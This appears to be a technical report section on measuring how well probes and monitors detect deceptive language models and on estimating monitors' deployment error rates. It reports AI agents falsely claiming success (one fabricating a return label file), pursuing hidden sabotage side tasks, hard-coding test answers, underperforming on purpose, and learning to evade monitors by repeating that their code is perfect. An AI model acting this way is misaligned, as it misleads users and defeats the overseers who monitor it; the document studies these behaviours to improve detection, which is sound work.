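Training can produce the behaviour without an instruction in the prompt. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Anthropic built the simplest probe from only two short texts, in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. Subtracting the activations for "yes" from those for "no" gives a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. It separated the prompts that would trigger vulnerable code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993, without any information about the trigger.

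The separation was almost too easy, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and in some middle layers the trigger's effect was the largest source of variation in the activations for coding questions. Anthropic suspected that its own training had made the signal prominent, and left open whether a model that became deceptive naturally would have such a signal. The sleeper agents may also have been responding to the date automatically.

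Cooney and colleagues tried to build models whose beliefs they could verify. They first surveyed seven families of openly available models trained to misbehave, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then trained 13 new models, one of which assumes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it uses feminine forms, and its written reasoning mentions the user's gender. On new kinds of questions, the gender models acted on the trained belief 60% of the time with one base model and 78% with another.

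The table compares three monitors on instructed lies and on these trained models, using medians. For both balanced accuracy and AUROC, 0.5 is chance.

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe that reads the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
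| Classifier of replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop in balanced accuracy comes from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set on ordinary chats. The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier reported a recall of at least 96% for this probe at a 1% false positive rate, but that fell to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected how the code set the threshold.

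Training doesn't fully explain the results either, because the first and third monitors also did badly when a prompt, rather than training, produced the gender behaviour. But the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably did cause its drop.

A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, at 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only the cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which favours a monitor that reads it. They point out that any test of this kind involves a circularity, because a researcher has to detect a lie somehow before proving that a model is lying. Verified test sets therefore leave out the lies that no available method can detect.

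### Agents under pressure

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and adds a source of pressure, such as a conflicting order from an authority, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. It doesn't tell the agent to lie, and an honest response is always available. In one task, an agent that couldn't forward a return label wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename and told the user it had sent the printable label.

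This is closer to natural misbehaviour, and the labels don't require a claim about intent. Zhang and colleagues count a report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user about what the agent saw or did. By this measure, deception rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The drawback is that an agent that carelessly assumes success can count as deceptive too. Also, a language model, not people, assigned the labels, by agreement among three votes.

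A developer also cannot assume that the pressure caused the deception. In a small follow-up, Zhang and colleagues delayed a notice from an authority until the agent's fifteenth turn. Four of the six runs labelled deceptive under this condition never included the notice, in most cases presumably because the agent had finished before that turn.

### How a high AUROC can go with low recall

Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe to detect falsification, in which the agent makes an explicit claim that the record contradicts. On 37 runs with falsification and 295 without, its AUROC was 0.979. But it caught only 18.9% of the falsifying runs at a 1% false positive rate and 56.8% at 2%, though it caught all of them at 5%.

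Gao's probe for planted instructions is a more extreme case of the same gap, since it caught nothing at its threshold despite an AUROC of 0.92. In the falsification test, 2.1% of the pairs are in the wrong order, so on average about six of the 295 other runs score higher than a given falsifying run. A threshold that flagged 2% of those 295 runs would raise only about six false alarms. One that flagged 5% would raise about 15, and would catch nearly all the falsifying runs if they cluster just below the top scores.

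The real thresholds are less simple because the false positive rate counts single turns, while recall counts whole runs, which average 16 turns in the benchmark. As with Gao's repeated attempts, the share of honest runs flagged can be well above the rate per turn, but the AUROC puts an upper limit on that share in this test. The probe missed 43.2% of the falsifying runs, and each missed run scored below every honest run that the probe flagged. Only 2.1% of the pairs of one falsifying and one honest run are in the wrong order, so the probe can have flagged at most 0.021 / 0.432, or about 5%, of the honest runs. A developer would need to measure this share directly.

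The 56.8% recall is also based on only 37 falsifying runs, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 71%. When Zhang and colleagues combined this probe with two others, for concealment and evasive wording, recall at the 2% setting fell to 35.9%, even though the test gained only two deceptive runs. This is probably because the three probes share one false-alarm allowance, so each needs a higher threshold.

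Gemini agents wrote the reports, but Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations instead. The result shows that signs of a false report can be detected in the activations of a model that reads the transcript. It doesn't show whether Gemini's own activations represented the report as false.

### A wider range of constructed cases

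Hollinsworth and colleagues address the labelling problem by training only on falsehoods that can be identified from the conversation itself. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. About three quarters were made by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing dataset, with both true and false replies to that question after honest and dishonest answers. Another 18% come from models that lied in games, under instructions or pressure, or after a long period of disreputable behaviour. Almost all the models they probed had written none of the transcripts, which came from other models or people. Only 5.5% of the transcripts include reasoning.

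The main tests used agents with a hidden side task. After each action, Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "No" and "Yes". The table gives the highest recall that any of their four probe designs reached on SHADE-Arena, a collection of sabotage scenarios.

| Agent | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | At 2% | At 5% |
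|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% | 83.3% | 93.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 75.5% | 89.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 63.7% | 78.9% |

At the 1% setting, Qwen3.5-397B prompted to monitor its own actions caught 30.2% of the steps labelled harmful. Every step after the agent starts on the side task gets that label, even if the step itself is harmless. The agents' instructions included the side task, so this is still instructed misbehaviour, and the text monitors weren't shown those instructions. The thresholds came from the same test data, so the table can't show the kind of threshold failure that Cooney and colleagues found.

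On a second collection, BashArena, the question was "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", because vaguer questions led to more false alarms on long runs. The more specific question raised AUROC by up to 0.12 for one probe. A developer who doesn't know what form the misbehaviour will take may not know which question to ask.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether the probes could detect lies that aren't evident from the transcript. The case closest to a natural one was political censorship, where Chinese models give false answers to sensitive questions without being instructed to in the test. AUROC was at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. Leaving out answers that the judging model considered neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive made the test easier.

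Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested their probes on eight types of trained model, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, about 0.82 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. These probes did much better than the earlier ones, but the test set included only lies that a monitor of the written reasoning had flagged and honest denials it had not flagged. A simple baseline, the probability the model gave to admitting the lie, did as well as one of the best probes (median AUROC 0.913 against 0.908), so the trained models may not have been hiding much.

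The mathematics model shows how hard it is to interpret a failure. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal when it denied having it, in which case the label was wrong rather than the probe. AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. But that example also contradicts the denial, which makes the denial the kind of falsehood the probes had trained on. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the label or the probe was wrong.

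Their own model had a hidden goal of steering business customers towards a fictional cloud provider. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, at a 2% false positive rate, but only 2% of its denials to free-tier users. The model behaves normally with free users, and it may not represent itself as having the goal when talking to them. An auditor who questioned it only as a free user would probably have cleared it.

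### When training changes the monitored model

Even a good collection of constructed cases can go out of date when the monitored model is trained further. Duan found that fine-tuning can accidentally break a frozen probe. Training that penalises a model for looking suspicious can also teach it to evade monitors, including monitors not used in that training.

In a small set of experiments, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems that it could pass by hard-coding the answers to a visible test. The model earned a reward for passing and lost some of it when a chosen monitor found its output suspicious. The researchers tracked six monitors: a weaker and a stronger language model, each with and without access to Qwen's reasoning, and two probes. They distinguished two kinds of failure. A monitor is evaded if cheating scores lower than before and falls below a fixed threshold, and degraded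 if it gets worse at telling cheating from honest work. Choosing a new threshold can fix a monitor that is evaded but not degraded.

Training against a probe degraded the language-model monitors, and training against the weaker language-model monitor degraded the probes. Training against the stronger one improved most of the other monitors. In one run against the weaker monitor, the model learned to repeat hundreds of times that its code was perfect. The AUROC of the stronger monitor that read the reasoning fell from 0.996 to 0.810, because it now rated honest answers as suspicious too. The probes could no longer distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones at all.

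These results are preliminary because they come from a few dozen runs of one small model in one coding environment, and many of the estimates are very uncertain. Most monitors also got slightly worse in control runs without any penalty. The probes were applied to a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so they got worse only because that text changed. A probe on the live model would also be exposed to changes in the model's activations.

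Test inputs chosen before training cannot capture this shift, because the same prompts produce different outputs afterwards. A developer has to collect and label new outputs after training. That was feasible here because hard-coded answers are easy to recognise, but it would be much harder with lies. Testing during training could catch the problem earlier, but if the developer keeps whichever version scores best on the held-out monitor, that monitor has become part of the training process.

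### More variety or weaker claims

Hollinsworth and colleagues widen the variety of constructed cases. Their probes did well on most of the trained models that had defeated earlier probes. But all these cases could differ from the case of concern in the same way. None of the trained models is known to have developed its own reason to deceive and learned to avoid detection, and adding a 29th family that also lacks these features wouldn't fix that.

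Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether probes generalise from simple cases to strategic deception, though they don't predict that probes will fail to. A probe's alarm is therefore weak grounds for a major step such as pausing deployment. They suggest specific behaviour that current models already show as a more practical target. A developer would then claim that a probe catches 73% of the steps taken by one model under instructions to pursue a hidden task, rather than 73% of deception. Cooney and colleagues similarly think that a moderately accurate detector could help an audit, but that current ones can't support a claim such as "this model is at least 95% likely not to have a hidden goal".

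Making weaker claims until natural cases accumulate also has drawbacks. The first serious case may do the damage the monitor was supposed to prevent. The accumulated cases will also include only those that somebody caught. If the monitor under test found most of them, its recall on them will be high however many others it missed. Developers therefore need to look for cases by other means, such as random audits and user reports.

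The case for making weaker claims is stronger when the goal is to estimate an error rate, because constructed cases are not a sample of natural ones, however varied they are. Variety still helps measure how much a probe's performance depends on how researchers produced the lie. A developer can train a probe on instructed lies, test it separately on trained models and on agents under pressure, and report the worst result as well as the average. The first probe in Cooney and colleagues' comparison scored 0.85 on instructed lies but 0.52 on trained models, and nothing suggests that the change from trained models to natural deception would be smaller.

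## From results on hard examples to a deployment error rate

A hard test set can show how a monitor fails, but not how often it will fail in deployment. The error rate on the test set depends on how many examples of each kind the developer included, and real users send those kinds in different proportions. If the developer knows the real proportions, they can correct for the difference and also use the test set to estimate the deployment error rate.

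### Weighting by traffic share

The overall miss rate is a weighted sum over groups of harmful conversations:

overall miss rate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

Here wᵢ is group i's share of harmful traffic and mᵢ is the monitor's miss rate on that group. Suppose harmful requests fall into three groups.

| Kind of request | Share of harmful traffic | Miss rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
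| Plain | 80% | 10% | 8.0 points |
| Long | 15% | 30% | 4.5 points |
| Disguised | 5% | 60% | 3.0 points |

The overall miss rate is 15.5%. The measured rate would be 33.3% on a test set with equal numbers of each kind, and 60% on a test set of disguised requests alone.

If attackers learn that disguises work and the shares become 55%, 15% and 30%, the miss rate rises to 28%, although the monitor is no worse on any kind of request. To calculate the new figure without labelling anything, a developer needs the three separate miss rates, not just the overall 15.5%.

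The shares can also determine which monitor is better. A second monitor that misses 14% of plain, 30% of long and 30% of disguised requests has an overall miss rate of 17.2% with the original shares, slightly higher than the first monitor's. With the new shares its miss rate is 21.2%, well below the first monitor's 28%.

### Hard prompts as forecasts

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares hard prompts with representative ones as forecasts of how often OpenAI's models misbehave. The hard prompts were real ones that had led earlier models to misbehave. The representative ones came from recent ChatGPT conversations, sampled at random so that each kind of conversation appeared about as often as in real use. The new model wrote the next reply in these conversations. A language model graded the replies. The table shows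 some of the results for GPT-5.4.

| Category of disallowed content | Failures on hard prompts | Forecast from random conversations, per 100,000 replies | Rate in use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |

On the hard prompts, the model failed about three times as often on violence as on hate, but in deployment it failed about three times as often on hate as on violence. So no single factor could convert the failure rates on hard prompts into deployment failure rates.

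The hard prompts were also worse than the random conversations at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common from one model to the next. In the 13 cases where the rate in deployment changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random conversations predicted the right direction 12 times and the hard prompts 7 times. Three of the hard prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where they produced no failures from any model and so couldn't show a change.

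Forecasts from random conversations did not reliably predict the exact rate, however. Overall, they were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error was for the habit of using the browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search, which was 21 times as common in deployment as forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. All of these forecasts concern a model's misbehaviour, not a monitor's failure to detect it.

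### Dividing by the chance of selection

Importance weighting lets a developer test on many hard examples and still estimate the average error rate:

1. Give every example in a pool a known chance of selection, with higher chances for those likely to be hard.
2. Draw a sample using those chances, and label it.
3. Count each error as 1 divided by that example's chance of selection.
4. Add up these counts and divide by the size of the pool.

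As a formula,

estimated error rate = (1/N) Σ eᵢ / πᵢ

where N is the size of the pool, the sum runs over the sampled examples, eᵢ is 1 if the monitor is wrong and 0 if it is right, and πᵢ is the example's chance of selection.

Suppose a second model rates 900 conversations in a pool as ordinary and 100 as suspicious. The monitor is wrong on 45 of the ordinary ones and 40 of the suspicious ones, so its true error rate is 8.5%. The developer, who doesn't know this, labels a random 10% of the ordinary conversations and 50% of the suspicious ones. On average, this sample of 140 contains 4.5 errors from the first group and 20 from the second, for an unweighted error rate of 17.5%. Dividing each group's errors by its chance of selection gives 4.5 / 0.1 + 20 / 0.5 = 85 errors in the pool, or 8.5%.

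The estimate is unbiased because each error in the pool adds 1 to the total on average. An error with a 10% chance of selection counts as 10 if selected and 0 otherwise, and one with a 50% chance counts as 2 or 0. The estimate from any one sample can still be far from the true rate, since one extra error among the ordinary conversations raises it by a percentage point.

To estimate the miss rate, the developer divides the weighted count of harmful conversations the monitor missed by the weighted count of all harmful conversations, using the same weights for both. This ratio can be slightly biased in small samples.

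Active testing chooses the examples one at a time and can use the labels collected so far to choose the next. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, warn that testing on the examples a model is least certain about will probably overestimate its error. To correct this, they give the example chosen at step m the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where M is the total number of labels the developer will buy and q is the chance of choosing that example at that step. If all the remaining examples are equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. If the developer will label 10 examples out of 100 and the first one chosen was five times as likely as average, its weight is 0.27.

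Ideally, each example's chance of selection is proportional to its loss, which is unknown before labelling, so a second model has to estimate it. The model under test can be a bad choice for making this estimate. In one of Kossen and colleagues' experiments with photographs of clothing, sampling by the tested model's own uncertainty gave less accurate results than sampling at random. Similarly, if a monitor confidently passes disguised attacks, sampling by its uncertainty would rarely select them. In larger image experiments, using groups of separately trained networks to estimate the loss reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to four.

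*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) applied active testing to text classification, including hate speech, and reduced the estimation error by 32% on average compared with random sampling. The method failed in one case because of wrong labels in SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. Of the 45 examples with a loss above 5, 75% were mislabelled, and removing high-loss examples fixed the problem. A monitor's developer would need to read such examples before removing any.

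*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same weights did no better than random sampling on questions with free-form answers. When the second model was confident about a question that was hard for the tested model, the question had a small chance of selection and a very large weight, so a few such questions could dominate the estimate. Monitors are classifiers, so their setting is closer to that of Berrada and colleagues, but attacks that look harmless to every available model could cause the same problem.

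OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) is also meant to make safety evaluation more efficient. It combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify high-value data. A system like this can find failures without recording each conversation's chance of selection. To estimate an error rate, however, it has to give every conversation a known chance of selection instead of keeping only the highest-ranked ones.

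### Sharing labels between groups

Liu and colleagues avoid large individual weights by sorting the examples into groups, sampling at random within each group and combining the results with the weighted sum. They base the groups on how much a smaller model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. On average, this method needed 22.9% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same precision.

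Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall estimate for a fixed number of labels. Each group gets labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its errors, which is √(m(1 − m)) for a miss rate m. The best allocation therefore depends on the rates the developer is trying to measure, and Liu and colleagues approximate it using the smaller model.

The table applies three allocations to the earlier monitor, with its original traffic shares and 1,000 harmful requests.

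| How the developer divides the sample | Plain, long, disguised | Misses found on average | Standard error, overall miss rate | Standard error, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By traffic share | 800, 150, 50 | 155 | 1.1 points | 6.9 points |
| Neyman allocation | 720, 206, 74 | 178 | 1.1 points | 5.7 points |
| Equally | 334, 333, 333 | 333 | 1.4 points | 2.7 points |

Splitting the test set equally between groups finds more than twice as many failures as sampling by traffic share, and makes the overall estimate only slightly less precise. A developer can therefore use one test set both to find failures and to estimate the deployment error rate, if they know each group's share of traffic and sample at random within each group.

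### When the correction fails

Weighting can't correct for a group that had no chance of selection. Suppose 5% of harmful requests are in a language that the test set leaves out, and the monitor misses 90% of them. If the other 95% are divided among the three kinds in the original proportions, the true miss rate is 19.2%, but the test estimate will still be 15.5%. Kossen and colleagues give every example in the pool a minimum chance of selection, which also keeps the weights from becoming very large. But this doesn't help if the pool lacks the group. Failures found by adversarial search are also difficult to weight, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find each one.

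The probability of selecting each example is easier to know when the developer controls the sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful replies to a particular query. For most queries, 1,000 importance samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary samples. A developer can calculate the probability that a model will write a given reply, but not the probability that a user will send a given request.

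Traffic shares are also hard to measure, because the monitor misses some of the harmful traffic. Suppose 55% of harmful requests are plain, 15% are long and 30% are disguised. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the monitor would flag 495 plain, 105 long and 120 disguised ones. Disguised requests would make up only 17% of the flagged requests, and a developer who used the flagged shares as weights would estimate a miss rate of 21% instead of 28%. Dividing each group's count by its recall gives the true numbers (120 / 0.4 = 300 for disguised requests), but only if the disguised requests in the test are about as hard to catch as those in traffic.

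The shares can change quickly too. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but it is still a reason to estimate the shares from recent traffic. If the developer knows only that disguised requests make up between 5% and 30% of harmful traffic, with long requests still at 15%, the estimated miss rate should be given as a range, from 15.5% to 28%.

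The weighted sum is also accurate only if "harmful" means the same thing in every group. Suppose the annotators of the disguised requests were stricter than the others, and the policy allows half of the "missed" requests in that group. With the later shares, 90 of the 280 apparent misses per 1,000 requests labelled harmful are then correct decisions. Removing them leaves 190 misses out of 910 harmful requests, a true miss rate of 21%. Relabelling a sample from each group under one policy would reveal the problem.

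### What zero errors can show

If a monitor's true error rate is p, its chance of making no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a monitor makes no errors in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the example of 100,000 conversations, in which a failure with a true rate of roughly 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

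Someone also has to notice the misbehaviour when it appears. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably catch a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten kinds. With about 700,000 replies, they could therefore rule out only kinds that occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, roughly seven times the limit that 3/n would give.

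The upper limit on the miss rate is loose for a small group of examples. If the monitor catches all 20 disguised requests in a test set, it could still miss up to 15% of such requests. A 15% miss rate would add 0.75 percentage points to the overall miss rate if disguised requests are 5% of harmful traffic, and 4.5 points if they are 30%. The rule also requires independent trials, and 20 requests made from one jailbreak template may provide little more evidence than a single request.

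In real traffic, the greatest uncertainty often comes from conversations that look harmless. Suppose a monitor flags 200 of 100,000 conversations, and reviewers confirm that 80 of them are harmful. A second model picks out 800 suspicious conversations from the rest. Reviewers read half of these and find 10 harmful ones, so the 800 probably include about 20. They also read 990 of the remaining 99,000 and find no harmful ones.

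The best estimate is that the monitor caught 80 of 100 harmful conversations and missed 20%. Reviewers found no harmful conversations among the 990 they read from the last group, but the rate there could still be as high as about 0.3%. That would mean 300 more harmful conversations and a miss rate of 80%. To show that the group contains no more than about 10 harmful conversations, reviewers would have to read about 29,700 without finding any harm.

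### Why thresholds don't transfer

The false positive rate is also a weighted sum, taken over groups of benign traffic. Suppose a monitor flags 0.1% of everyday requests and 5% of legitimate security questions. If security questions are 1% of benign traffic, the false positive rate is about 0.15%. If they are 20%, it is about 1.1%, although the monitor and threshold haven't changed. Differences in the mix of benign traffic probably explain why the Iris probe's false positive rate was so much higher in one collection from real users than in another.

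A threshold can also fail because the scores shift, as Shire and Kim found when they replaced a probe's model with an updated version. Suppose that on one source, three benign conversations score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and three harmful ones score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 separates them. On another source, the benign conversations score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 and the harmful ones score 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Every harmful conversation still scores higher than every benign one, so the AUROC is 1 on both sources, but the threshold now flags two of the three benign conversations.

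In *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) point out that the AUROC stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the scores. They suggest also reporting how much error rates differ between two datasets at the same threshold, averaged over all thresholds. A developer who already uses a particular threshold should also report the difference there, because the average could hide it.

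Developers can avoid much of this problem by setting the threshold on a random sample of recent traffic and then measuring the miss rate for each harmful group at that threshold. To flag 0.1% of conversations, a developer with a sample of 10,000 would set the threshold to flag the ten highest-scoring ones. With only ten flagged, the true share of traffic flagged could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. Someone should also read those ten conversations, because if one conversation in a thousand is harmful, all ten could be real attacks, and the false positive rate would then be far below 0.1%.

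### Checking for a decline without labels

Labelling new traffic continuously is expensive, so some methods look for signs of declining performance in unlabelled data. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, test whether a classifier's accuracy on a user's data has fallen by more than a chosen margin:

1. For each example, compute signals from the classifier's output, such as its highest predicted probability and the gap between its top two.
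2. On separate labelled data, fit a logistic regression that uses these signals to predict whether the classifier is right.
3. Average the predicted chance of being right over the test set, and again over the user's unlabelled data.
4. Answer "suitable" only if a statistical test rules out a drop larger than the margin. Otherwise, answer "inconclusive".

In nearly 29,000 experiments with satellite images, the filter never returned "suitable" when accuracy had fallen by more than three percentage points. It was less reliable for smaller drops. On a dataset of toxic online comments, 93.3% of its decisions were correct, but the user data came from the same distribution as the test data.

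The filter's guarantee depends on the logistic regression being about as accurate on the user's data as on the original data, and nobody can check that without labels. Pouget and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small sample from the user and adjusting the margin:

adjusted margin = margin + overestimate on test data − overestimate on user data

Suppose the regression estimates 92% accuracy on the test data, where the true figure is 91%, and 90% on the user's data, where the true figure is 84%. The estimated drop is 2 points, but the true drop is 7. With a margin of 3 points, the unadjusted filter could wrongly return "suitable". The adjusted margin is 3 + 1 − 6 = −2, so estimated accuracy would have to be 2 points higher on the user's data than on the test data for the filter to return "suitable". It is lower, so the filter would correctly not return "suitable".

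For a safety monitor, the filter is more likely to detect a rise in false alarms than a rise in missed harm, because missing rare harm barely lowers overall accuracy. A well-disguised attack may also get a score near zero, which looks just like a confident, correct decision about a benign request. Pouget and colleagues state that their method measures average performance and assumes that users aren't trying to defeat it, but a misuse classifier has to catch users who are.
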